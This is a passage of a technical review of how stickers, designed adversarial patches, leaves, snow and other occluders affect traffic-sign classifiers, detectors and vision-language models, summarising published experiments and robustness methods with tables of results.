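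In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured how much a patch's position matters, using ImageNet photographs of everyday objects. They pasted patches with designed patterns at positions all over the photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50 classifier labelled the results. One patch that filled 5% of the image fooled the classifier on 39% of photographs when placed at random, but 84% of photographs had at least one position where it succeeded.

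With a patch a quarter of that size, the figure for random positions fell to 19%, but the figure for the worst position fell only to 79%. Both percentages would probably be lower for ordinary stickers, because these patches had patterns designed to mislead a network. The search was also less restricted than the one by Bayzidi and colleagues, because each photograph could have its own worst position.

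### Does the sticker's pattern matter?

Bayzidi and colleagues argue that hiding a sign's important features does more harm than a sticker's printed pattern does. In their field test, Adversarial Patch covered more of the signs than the other methods but had almost no effect, presumably because it left the important features visible. RP2 worked on some signs, and after inspecting the results, the researchers attributed its success to where it covered the sign.

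The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pattern from that of position, because the three methods differed in both. The search for ordinary stickers also involved choosing among different stickers, so it may have favoured some designs as well as positions. A fairer test would compare plain and patterned stickers of the same size in the same places.

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) attached plain white squares, plain black squares and three designed patches to a printed stop sign. A small robot car ran the detector YOLOv5n on its camera images. The table shows how the average confidence score changed compared with the uncovered sign. Each value is an average over three positions.

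| Patch size and distance | Uncovered score | Plain white | Plain black | Designed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.3 m | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Large, 0.3 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.6 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.9 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At the closest distance, small designed patches lowered the score while small plain squares had no effect, so the pattern clearly mattered. Large plain squares lowered the score about 70% as much as large designed patches. Farther away, designed patches had no consistent advantage over plain squares, perhaps because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns. With nothing covering the sign, the score ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across distances with no steady trend, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

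None of the patches reduced the average score below 0.40, so a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would usually still have reported the sign. Each average covers three positions, so the score at one of them could have been much lower.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, provide the best evidence against the argument that a sticker's effect depends mostly on what it hides. They tested a small ResNet on 32 by 32 pixel GTSRB images, with patches that filled 6% of the image and left the central 10 by 10 pixels uncovered. The error rate was 2.7% without patches, 12.5% with a patch at a fixed spot near one corner, and 95.4% when the patches could start at random positions around the centre. A designed pattern can evidently cause many errors even when the middle of the sign stays visible.

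That figure is a worst case, even though the positions were random. A program designed a new pattern for every image, made 33 attempts and counted the network as fooled if any of them worked. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, 33 attempts would fool the network on 95% of images. The patches were also digital, and a printed sticker can't change its pattern to suit each photograph. The patches may also have covered some important features. A sign in these images is about 27 pixels wide, so the digits of a speed limit extend beyond the protected centre.

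A sticker's colour can matter too. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025), larger black stickers made a classifier more confident in its wrong answers. With white stickers, that confidence first rose with size and then fell. If only the hidden area mattered, both colours should have had the same effect. However, the test used only three images, and the black and white stickers were not always in the same places.

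Bayzidi and colleagues' argument therefore holds up fairly well for ordinary stickers on real signs, but not for patterns that a program designed for a particular network.

### Leaves and snow on five photographs

Leaves and snow don't have designed patterns, so they should cause errors mainly by hiding parts of the sign. Etim and Szefer tested both on LISA-CNN, a small classifier with three convolutional layers trained on the American LISA dataset. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024), they digitally added a maple, oak or poplar leaf to photographs of five signs. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), they used nine computer-generated patches of snow on five photographs from Google Street View.

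Both studies searched for the most damaging position and reported only that one. The table shows how often the classifier misread each sign.

| Sign | Confidence uncovered (snow study) | Misread with leaves | Misread with snow | Most common wrong answer with snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85% | 1 of 3 | 9 of 9 | Speed limit 25 |
| Yield | 68% | 0 of 3 | 7 of 9 | Speed limit 35 |
| Turn right | 95% | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | Stop |
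| Pedestrian crossing | 87% | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | Stop ahead |
| Merge | 77% | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | Pedestrian crossing |

The classifier misread 10 of 15 combinations with leaves and 43 of 45 with snow. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a leaf or a lump of snow that landed on a sign by chance would cause an error. Neither study includes random positions for comparison.

The last three signs in the table are yellow diamonds that differ only in their black symbols, much as German speed limits differ only in their digits. Every leaf and patch of snow could make LISA-CNN misclassify them. Most of the leaves failed to do so for the stop and yield signs, which have their own outlines and colours. So far, these results match Bayzidi and colleagues' explanation.

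The merge sign also supports the paper's claim that hiding part of a sign matters more than the pattern of whatever hides it. The classifier labelled the sign "pedestrian crossing" with 96% to 97% confidence for each of the three leaves and nine patches of snow. It was about 20 percentage points more confident in this wrong label than in the right one for the uncovered Street View sign, so the error could not have been spotted from a low confidence score.

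Other errors are harder to explain only by what the patch covers. With six of the nine snow patches, LISA-CNN classified the yellow turn-right sign as a stop sign, although the two differ in shape and colour. A network this small may respond to white snow somewhat as it does to white letters.

The classifier also misread the stop sign far more often with snow than with leaves. With the maple leaf, it mistook the sign for a pedestrian crossing, with 59% confidence. With the oak and poplar leaves, it still gave the right answer, with 65% and 88% confidence. The nine patches of snow produced four different wrong answers, with confidences from 33% to 82%.

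The snow may have impaired recognition more because it covered more of the sign. The leaf study used leaves 10% to 50% the size of the sign, but neither study reports how much of the sign was covered when each error occurred. A misreading would be much less surprising with 50% of the sign covered than with 10%.

LISA-CNN also has to assign a type of sign to every image. The YOLOv7 detector that Riya and colleagues tested with snow could miss a stop sign altogether, so its failures aren't directly comparable with LISA-CNN's.

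### Why LISA-CNN fails where other networks succeed

The simplest explanation for the difference between these results and the perfect score for stop signs in the field test is how much of the sign was covered. The ordinary stickers in that test covered about 18% of a sign, while some of the leaves may have covered more than twice as much. The larger networks might also misread a stop sign if 40% of it were covered.

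Whether a sticker works also depends on the network. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sticker attack RP2 and the classifier LISA-CNN, which was only 91% accurate on ordinary test images. The stickers made LISA-CNN misclassify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. When Bayzidi and colleagues applied RP2 to larger networks, accuracy on the stop sign stayed at 100%.

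When Bayzidi and colleagues tested each network on the sticker layouts that hurt it most, ResNet accuracy was 9% with 18 layers and 20% with 152. VGG16 kept 36% with only 16 layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the differences.

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, separated the effect of a network's design from that of its training data. They trained the LISA-CNN design and two other traffic-sign networks on both LISA and GTSRB. They printed stop signs with patterns designed to make each network classify them as a particular wrong sign, and moved a camera towards them. Each pattern had an inconspicuous version and a clearly visible one. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack worked.

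| Network | Parameters | Trained on LISA: inconspicuous / visible | Trained on GTSRB: inconspicuous / visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN design | 0.7 million | 100% / 100% | 2% / 39% |
| GTSRB-CNN design | 16.5 million | 52% / 61% | 3% / 5% |
| Spatial transformer network | 0.9 million | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

The LISA-CNN design failed in every frame when trained on LISA, but in far fewer frames when trained on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues think this is because LISA is smaller. Their version of it has 6,834 images, while GTSRB has almost 52,000.

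LISA also has only 16 classes, compared with 43 in GTSRB, which may matter for stop signs. GTSRB includes the red no-entry sign, so a network trained on it can't recognise a stop sign by its red face alone. If none of LISA's 16 classes is another mostly red sign, LISA-CNN could learn to rely on colour alone and might fail when snow covers much of the red. The experiment can't separate the effects of the number of images and the choice of classes, because both changed together.

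The low figures for GTSRB may also make those networks look more robust than they are. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. Any other wrong answer counted as a failed attack, even though the network had still misread the sign.

Training on GTSRB doesn't guarantee protection against stickers. Eykholt and colleagues fooled their own GTSRB-CNN in 87.5% of frames with stickers on a stop sign, while Pavlitska and colleagues fooled the same design in no more than 5%. Eykholt and colleagues had replaced the German stop signs in the training data with American ones, which may have contributed to the gap, as may the different methods the two groups used to design their patterns.

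A spatial transformer is a component that can shift, rotate or enlarge the image before the rest of the network classifies it. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* that networks with this component best resisted shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. In the tests by Pavlitska and colleagues, such a network withstood three of the four printed signs but misread the fourth in every frame. That network has barely more parameters than LISA-CNN, which is further evidence that a network's size does not reliably predict its robustness.

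A more basic problem is that the studies on leaves and snow each used only one photograph of a stop sign, so the nine patches of snow were nine tests of the same image. Even if LISA-CNN correctly read 60% of stop signs under the worst snow, a study with one randomly chosen photograph would have a 40% chance of picking a sign that the model misreads.

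## What goes wrong inside the network, and do newer architectures avoid it?

A lump of snow on a stop sign removes evidence by hiding some red paint and perhaps part of a letter, and it adds misleading evidence because it appears as a white shape with its own edges. No network can recover paint that the camera didn't record, but a network could learn to disregard the snow, so it matters how much of the harm comes from each effect.

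Suppose a network divides a stop sign into ten cells, scores each cell as evidence for a stop sign, and averages the scores. Each visible cell scores 1. If neutral grey hides four cells, those score 0 and the average falls from 1 to 0.6. If leaves hide the same four cells and their texture counts against a stop sign, each might score −0.5. The average is then (6 × 1 − 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.4. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the network would detect the sign behind the grey but miss the one behind the leaves, although 40% of the sign is covered in both cases.

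Lost evidence matters less to a classifier, which only compares classes. If the same grey lowers the evidence for "no entry" from 0.5 to 0.3, "stop" still scores higher, at 0.6. But misleading evidence can make the wrong class score highest, which may be why snow made LISA-CNN mistake a turn-right sign for a stop sign.

### From local filters to a final score

A convolutional network starts with filters that cover only a few pixels. A filter for vertical edges might subtract the brightness of the pixels on its left from the brightness of those on its right. If a grey patch covers part of a red sign, the result is zero inside the patch, because all the pixels there are equal. At the border of the patch, one side of the filter lies on grey and the other on red, so the filter registers an edge that the sign doesn't have. Leaves produce such edges all over the area they cover.

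Later layers combine the results of neighbouring filters. The part of the image that can affect a feature is its receptive field (*PatchCURE*, 2023). With filters 3 pixels wide, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 11 after five. An occluder's influence spreads at the same rate, so after five layers a hidden square 16 pixels wide can affect features across a square 26 pixels wide, which has 2.6 times the area.

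Scattered snow leaves fewer small patches completely visible than a single block that hides the same number of pixels. If flakes hide 10% of the pixels at random, only 39% of 3 by 3 pixel patches are completely visible, and only 7% of 5 by 5 patches. If one square block hides 10% of a region 100 pixels wide, about 87% of the 5 by 5 patches remain completely visible.

Experiments with CLIP, which has transformer and convolutional versions, fit this calculation. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered photographs of 18 vehicle types with grey, in steps from 0% to 100% of the image. A convolutional version of CLIP kept on average 72% of its original accuracy when the grey extended in from one side, but only 38% when it consisted of dots 1 to 3 pixels wide.

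Near the end of the network, many classifiers average each feature over the whole image, a step called average pooling. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested how much harm missing features do before and after the other layers have processed them, by setting a random share of the features in ResNet-50 to zero at one of five points. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet.

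| Where the features were removed | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first block of layers | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| Before the second block | 45.09% | 4.91% | 0.23% |
| Before the third block | 69.19% | 28.35% | 0.52% |
| Before the fourth block | 73.95% | 64.12% | 18.95% |
| Just before average pooling | 75.74% | 75.21% | 73.57% |

Setting three quarters of the features to zero just before pooling barely affects recognition, but setting one quarter to zero at the start ruins it. Just before pooling, the zeros shrink the evidence for every class by about the same factor, like the grey in the ten-cell example, so the highest-scoring class usually stays the same. Zeros at the start leave holes, and the remaining layers turn the edges of those holes into false features.

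The last row of the table would be less reassuring for a detector, because evidence that shrinks to a quarter could easily fall below a threshold. The ten-cell mean is also only a rough model of YOLO detectors, which don't average over the whole photograph.

### When a network answers "crossword puzzle"

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found direct signs of false features. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly classified the images as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", labels that fit the pattern of black squares quite well. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the wrong labels had little to do with the object in the photograph.

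The network's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, so the loss of useful pixels can't explain most of the errors. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, it kept its original prediction far more often. The visible pixels were the same as before, so much of the original failure must have come from how the network processed the black squares. The retrained network may also have learned to make better use of small parts of objects.

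False features also make saliency maps from masked images less reliable. When Jain and colleagues made these maps with eight different fill colours, the maps for ResNet-50 agreed with one another hardly more than random maps would.

### Painting over the leaves

*OASIC* treats the two effects separately. It replaces the occluder with plain grey to remove the misleading evidence, then uses its estimate of how much of the image is covered to pick a classifier trained for that amount of missing evidence.

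In one study, researchers cut foliage, smoke and rubble out of photographs and pasted them over pictures of 196 types of car, in irregular, cloud-like shapes covering up to 90% of the image. A classifier trained on uncovered cars lost more accuracy to foliage and rubble than to smoke, and least to plain grey patches. Saliency maps suggested a reason, because the highlighted areas stayed on the visible parts of the car when the patches were grey but often moved onto the patches when they were foliage or rubble. The maps are only a few examples judged by eye, but the loss of accuracy is consistent with them.

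OASIC first has to find the occluder with no information about what it is. It stores features from one clean photograph of each type of car, then scores every part of a new image by how much it differs from any of the stored features. A leaf gets a high score because none of the clean cars has leaves on it.

The program then needs a cut-off between "occluder" and "car". It uses Otsu's method, which tries every cut-off and picks the one that maximises

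*share below* × *share above* × (*difference between the two means*)².

Suppose six pixels score 0.1, one scores 0.3 and three score 0.8. A cut-off just above 0.3 gives 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.13)² = 0.095. A cut-off just above 0.1 gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.675 − 0.1)² = 0.079. The program picks the higher cut-off because it gives the larger result, and turns the three 0.8 pixels grey. Otsu's method splits any image with varied scores into two groups, so the program could also paint over part of an uncovered object.

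The table shows how well the scores separate covered pixels from visible ones. Each number is the percentage of cases in which a random covered pixel gets a higher score than a random visible one, so guessing would give 50.

| Share of image covered | Foliage | Smoke | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| 40% | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| 60% | 87 | 88 | 82 |
| 80% | 67 | 76 | 58 |

OASIC works well up to about 60% coverage and poorly at 80%, perhaps because so little of the car is left to compare with the occluder. At 80% foliage, OVSeg, a program that finds whatever a user names, scored 74 when given the word "vegetation", while OASIC scored 67. OASIC was clearly ahead at lower levels.

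For the final step, the researchers trained a separate copy of the classifier for each maximum level of covering, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If OASIC estimates that 43% of an image is covered, it uses the copy trained on images that were 0% to 40% covered. Each copy did best near the top of its training range.

Measured by the area under the curve of accuracy plotted against the amount of covering, OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained on uncovered cars and 18.5 points higher than one trained on cars behind foliage. Painting over the occluder and choosing the right copy both contributed to the improvement.

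In the ten-cell example, painting the leaves grey raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6. It can't bring the score back to 1. If the program also paints over one visible cell by mistake, the score is only 0.5. The remaining improvement has to come from the copies trained on covered images.

It is unclear how well this would work on road signs. OASIC names the car in an image already known to contain one, so it would help a classifier but not a detector that misses a sign. Snow on a sign's white border might also look too ordinary to get a high score. The artificial foliage is probably a smaller problem than it seems. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) ranked 14 classifiers by their accuracy on covered objects, and several kinds of artificial occluder gave nearly the same order as real ones.

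The study by Kassaw and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about specialised designs. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network that, like OASIC, roughly locates the occluder and relies on the visible parts. This network had beaten ordinary networks on partly covered vehicles, but it came last on the more varied images in Kassaw and colleagues' study, even when nothing was covered.

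### How a transformer combines distant patches

If a branch hides the middle of a stop sign, the left and right edges are still visible but far apart. A transformer can combine the two edges in its first layer, but a convolutional network with small filters can do so only after many layers, and by then features of the branch have mixed with both.

A vision transformer uses a calculation called attention. It divides the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, it multiplies that patch's query with the key of every patch in the image, which gives each a match score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the patch's new features are the weighted average of all the values. These weights depend on what the image contains, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights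 to every image.

In the ten-cell example, suppose the six visible cells have a match score of 2 and the four leafy cells have 0. Attention converts scores to weights with the exponential function, so each visible cell gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a leafy one. The weighted average is (6 × 7.4 − 4 × 0.5) / (6 × 7.4 + 4) ≈ 0.88, compared with 0.4 for the plain mean, so attention nearly cancels both effects of the leaves.

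Whether this happens depends on what the network has learned. If the leafy cells have the match score of 2 and the visible ones have 0, the result is −0.25, much worse than the plain mean. The classifier in OASIC is a transformer (DINOv2, which Lazar and colleagues also used to grade how covered road signs were), and foliage still interfered with its classifications.

### The patch-removal experiments of 2021

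Naseer and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that transformers can recognise images well even when parts are missing. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches and blacked out a random selection. With half the patches black, ResNet-50 got 0.1% of the images right, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, got 70%. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, still got 37% right with 90% of the patches black.

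The difference can't be due only to lost evidence, because both networks had the same visible patches. In an even clearer test, the researchers shrank each photograph and placed it in one corner of a black image, so the object was smaller but completely visible. DeiT-S got 62.9% right and ResNet-50 only 5.4%.

The gap narrowed considerably when Naseer and colleagues removed a few large blocks instead of many small patches. A lorry in front of a sign is more like a large block, so the headline results probably overstate the advantage for signs covered that way.

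### Was it the architecture or the training?

ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and is usually trained with simpler methods than most transformers. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argues that comparisons of this kind therefore don't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training. In one test, patches with misleading textures covered up to 10% of each image. DeiT-S, a transformer, had an accuracy of 47.7%, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it reached 49.1%. The transformer still did better on some other tests, such as unusual photographs and noisy images.

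Newer convolutional networks also close much of the gap. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) repeated the patch-removal test on 5,000 ImageNet images. The models they tested included ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B.

| Patches removed | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
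|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 50%, each 16 pixels wide | 2% | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| 90%, each 16 pixels wide | 0% | 34% | 20% | 54% |
| 50%, each 8 pixels wide | 1% | 58% | 40% | 88% |

With half the larger patches removed, ConvNeXt-B does as well as ViT-B, so most of the original gap is due to a weakness of ResNet-50 rather than of convolutional networks in general.

The last row suggests that the size of the holes matters as much as the architecture. ViT-B divides images into patches 16 pixels wide. When the holes are also 16 pixels wide, each patch can be entirely visible or entirely black. The network can then give the black patches little weight. With holes 8 pixels wide, only about 6% of its patches are completely visible and another 6% completely black, so it could discount few patches without losing visible parts of the image. Swin-B starts from patches 4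 pixels wide, which still fit inside the smaller holes, and it loses much less accuracy. Branches and snow don't line up with any network's grid, but Naseer and colleagues shifted their black patches off the grid in one test. The transformers remained well ahead of ResNet-50, though the largest transformer lost a lot of accuracy.

Filter size may explain part of the difference between convolutional networks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested a convolutional network with filters up to 31 cells wide, which give its early layers a large receptive field. It did about as well as a transformer when random patches were missing, and better when the missing patches came from the main object. A similarly trained convolutional network with small filters failed badly once half the image was gone. Training alone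 is therefore unlikely to explain the results, and attention isn't the only way to cope with missing patches.

The CLIP experiment comes closest to a fair comparison, because the convolutional and transformer versions had the same general training, a similar number of parameters and the same accuracy on uncovered vehicles (34.8%). The table shows how much of that accuracy each version kept, averaged across all levels of covering.

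| Type of covering | Convolutional CLIP | Transformer CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Grey sliding in from one side | 72% | 75% |
| Six vertical bars | 50% | 55% |
| Random squares of a grid | 49% | 65% |
| Small dots (snow) | 38% | 60% |
| Thin streaks (rain) | 33% | 55% |

The transformer did far better than the other network with scattered covering and about the same with one large cover. Its advantage with snow can't come from ignoring covered patches, because the small grey dots fell in almost every patch. It may simply react less to small specks within a patch. These results suggest that the transformer would be better at recognising road signs through falling snow or thin twigs, but not signs partly hidden by a lorry. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, and both networks were wrong about most of the vehicles even with nothing covered.

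Kassaw and colleagues used real occluders in cropped video frames of 23 kinds of object, mostly animals. They trained the classifiers only on uncovered objects. The table compares four of these classifiers with people on 184 images per occlusion level.

| | Nothing covered | Up to 50% covered | More than 50% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 80% | 69% | 62% |
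| ViT-B (transformer) | 67% | 66% | 61% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 92% | 83% | 74% |
| People | 95% | 86% | 80% |

Swin-B is the most accurate of the four at every level, but it loses 17 percentage points between the first column and the last, the same as ResNet-50. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls at about the same rate for all the networks, and that a network that does better on covered objects is usually just better in general. ViT-B is an exception in this sample because it loses only 6 points, though its accuracy is low to begin with. In a separate test with artificial fences and grids, where the object shows through the gaps, the networks fell further behind people, and the convolutional ones did worst. A sign behind a leafy branch may be a similar case.

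### Do transformer detectors do better?

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) suggests two places where Faster R-CNN loses a heavily covered object. The stage that proposes regions may draw a poor box, and the stage that classifies regions may mislabel the object even when the box is good. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

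*Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou, Zhang and Wijaya, 2023) compares the transformer detector DETR with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The researchers divided each photograph into 100 patches and blacked out a random selection. The table shows each detector's mAP.

| Patches blacked out | DETR | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
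| 20% | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.299 |
| 40% | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| 60% | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| 80% | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

DETR has a small lead at 20% occlusion and none at 80%. All three detectors are nearly useless at 60%, far worse than transformer classifiers in similar tests. The test used only 128 photographs and is weak evidence about distant road signs, which can fit inside a single patch.

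Zou and colleagues also pasted stickers with designed patterns into the photographs. YOLOv5 had the highest mAP at 0.548, followed by DETR at 0.512 and Faster R-CNN at 0.495. OccDet-Calib also showed only a small difference in recall between Deformable DETR and YOLOv8m. In the sticker tests, DETR classified one sticker as a person with 96% confidence. When a sticker overlapped an object, attention weights for that object often shifted to the sticker, similar to the high match score for the leafy cells.

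Detection transformers have improved since then. *RF-DETR* (2025) reports that its smallest model matches the medium-sized versions of YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 on ordinary COCO photographs. If the pattern Kassaw and colleagues found for classifiers also holds for detectors, a better detection transformer should also find more partly covered signs, even if its recall falls just as steeply as more of the sign is hidden.

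### Asking a vision-language model what a sign means

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in text. Because it has learned from a vast range of pictures and text, it might infer a hidden part of a sign from general knowledge. *Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 traffic signs under UK rules, with four systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

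Each sign appeared at seven levels of visibility, from 100% down to 10%. At the six lower levels, a rectangle covered part of the sign, either at a random position or extending up from the bottom edge. Including the uncovered version, this made 13 images per sign and 390 in total. Each of the four systems described every image three times, which gave 4,680 answers.

One system described the sign directly, another reasoned step by step first, and a third followed a fixed order of visual details, content and context. A fourth split the work between three specialised roles and combined their answers. The step-by-step system had the highest average score, 5.33 out of 10, and the three-role system had the lowest, 3.41.

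Two AI judges marked the answers. One scored them from 0 to 10, and the other, which was stricter, decided only whether each answer meant the same as a description two of the researchers had written. The table, calculated from the published counts, combines the results for all four systems and both covering methods.

| Visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Answers scoring above 7 that the strict judge also accepted |
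|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

The share of good answers fell steadily until half of the image was hidden, then dropped sharply. When 30% or less of the image was visible, the strict judge rejected more than half of the answers that had scored above 7, so by that standard a fluent, plausible description of a heavily covered sign was more likely to be wrong than right.

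Covering signs with a rectangle that grew from the bottom did less harm than covering a random block. Noe and colleagues explain that the text and symbols are often in the upper part of a sign, which stays visible longer. This resembles the result for snow on stop signs, where covering the top did more harm. But the test had no rectangle that grew from the top, so it can't show whether the top matters more than the bottom. A random block may do more harm simply because it often covers the middle.

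The scores are uncertain because both judges were also GPT-4o, and a model may favour answers from a copy of itself. One researcher marked 49 answers by hand without seeing the judges' scores. Those marks agreed well with the scores from 0 to 10 (a correlation of 0.81), but the strict judge rejected 17 answers that the researcher had accepted and accepted none that the researcher had rejected. The scores in the table's strict column are therefore probably too low.

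GPT-4o also dates from 2024, well before the current generation of models, and Noe and colleagues leave GPT-5 and open models to later work. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well current vision-language models recognise partly covered signs.

A larger benchmark from the same year, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), compares more kinds of model: ordinary classifiers, networks that first learn from unlabelled images, and vision-language models such as CLIP and LLaVA. It contains over a million images of 454 types of sign from around the world. CLIP did well on rare signs and on datasets left out of its training. The benchmark's test of unclear images groups covered signs with blurred and otherwise degraded ones, so a model could score well on it by tolerating blur.

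## Can training make detectors tolerate covered signs?

The most direct way to make a network tolerate covered signs is to include some in its training images. Researchers can photograph signs behind branches, which is slow, or write a short program that pastes shapes over ordinary photographs. They can also change the network itself so that it evaluates the visible parts separately or estimates which parts are hidden.

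### Training on real photographs of covered signs

Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues had volunteers take 5,746 photographs of signs in city streets for their 2025 paper, *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*. The photographs, which anyone can download, show 26 types of sign, some fully visible and some partly hidden. The paper's YOLO11x model had trouble once more than 50 to 60% of a sign was covered.

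The photographs are spread very unevenly across sign types. The three most common types account for 51.5% of them and the ten rarest for 4.4%, and one type has only one unobstructed photograph. The researchers therefore used only 12 types and added pictures from another open dataset. The 12 include give way, pedestrian crossing, turn left and turn right, but not stop. The only speed limit among them is 40, so a network could recognise it without telling its digits from those of other limits.

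The table shows the main results.

| Network | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | Visible signs | Visible signs | 95% |
| YOLO11x | Visible signs | Covered signs | 64% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Visible signs | Covered signs | 56% |
| ResNet | Visible signs | Covered signs | 52% |
| YOLO11x and a small custom network | Artificially covered signs | Covered signs | 55% to 82% |
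| Small custom network | Visible and covered signs | Not specified | 96% |
| VGG16 | Visible and covered signs | Not specified | 99% |

YOLO11x is best known as a detector, but the paper reports plain accuracy on photographs sorted by type, so the researchers probably used it as a classifier. If so, none of these results shows how often a detector would miss a covered sign in a street scene.

Gimaletdinova and colleagues conclude that a training set must include real photographs of covered signs. They may be right, but the experiments that produced the 64% and 99% figures differ in more than their training photographs.

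### What else could explain the 99%?

The two figures belong to different networks. The paper doesn't report how VGG16 did after training on visible signs alone, or how YOLO11x did after training on the mixed set. The training method also made a large difference. EfficientNetB0 reached 50.63% and ResNet 51.9% when the researchers started from pretrained networks and retrained only the output layer, but EfficientNetB0 was among the best when they retrained every layer. These low scores on covered signs could therefore come from poor training in general. The paper doesn't give the two networks' accuracy on visible signs, which would settle this.

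Some of the drop from 95% to 64% could also be due to a difference in where the photographs came from. YOLO11x was trained on 11,000 images of visible signs, almost twice as many as the volunteers took altogether, so most of the training images must have been altered copies or pictures from elsewhere. The visible test signs may have come from the same sources as these, and the covered ones from the volunteers.

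Some of the test sets seem to have been small. The scores of 50.63% and 51.9% match 40 and 41 correct answers out of 79. The scores on covered signs, 56.25% and 52.08% before rounding, match 27 and 25 out of 48. Larger test sets could give the same percentages, but with 48 photographs the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

But the mix of visible and covered signs in the test can't explain VGG16's 99% accuracy. Even if only a quarter of the test photographs showed covered signs and VGG16 made all its mistakes on those, it would still have recognised 96% of the covered signs.

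A bigger worry is that the paper doesn't describe how the researchers divided the photographs into training and test sets. Suppose the volunteers took five photographs of each sign and a program chose 80% of the photographs at random for training. Then 99.8% of the test photographs would show a sign that also appears in the training set, probably behind the same branch and in front of the same wall. A network could do very well on this test by recognising the place. Putting all photographs of each sign in the same set would prevent this.

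The uneven numbers of each sign type could also help the network. One type accounts for 1,243 of the covered photographs, at least a quarter of the collection's total. If that type is among the 12, as seems likely, a network could get many covered signs right just by choosing it whenever the visible part was unclear. Per-type accuracy would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only overall figures.

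The result for artificial covers is even harder to interpret. The researchers pasted squares, stripes and other shapes over visible signs, trained the two networks on these images and tested them on real covered signs. The paper gives a range of 55% to 82% without saying which network got which score. YOLO11x had scored 64% after training without any covers, so training with artificial ones may have lowered its score by as much as 9 points or raised it by as much as 18.

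### Pasted covers that did help

*Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* (Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman, 2024) reports a clear benefit from training with artificial covers. The study used German images of ten speed limits and the sign that ends a limit. A program picked one of ten pictures of natural obstructions, scaled it to between 1% and 70% of the sign's bounding box, rotated it and pasted it somewhere in the box. An obstruction scaled to 65% of the box could hide from 55% to 83% of a round sign's face.

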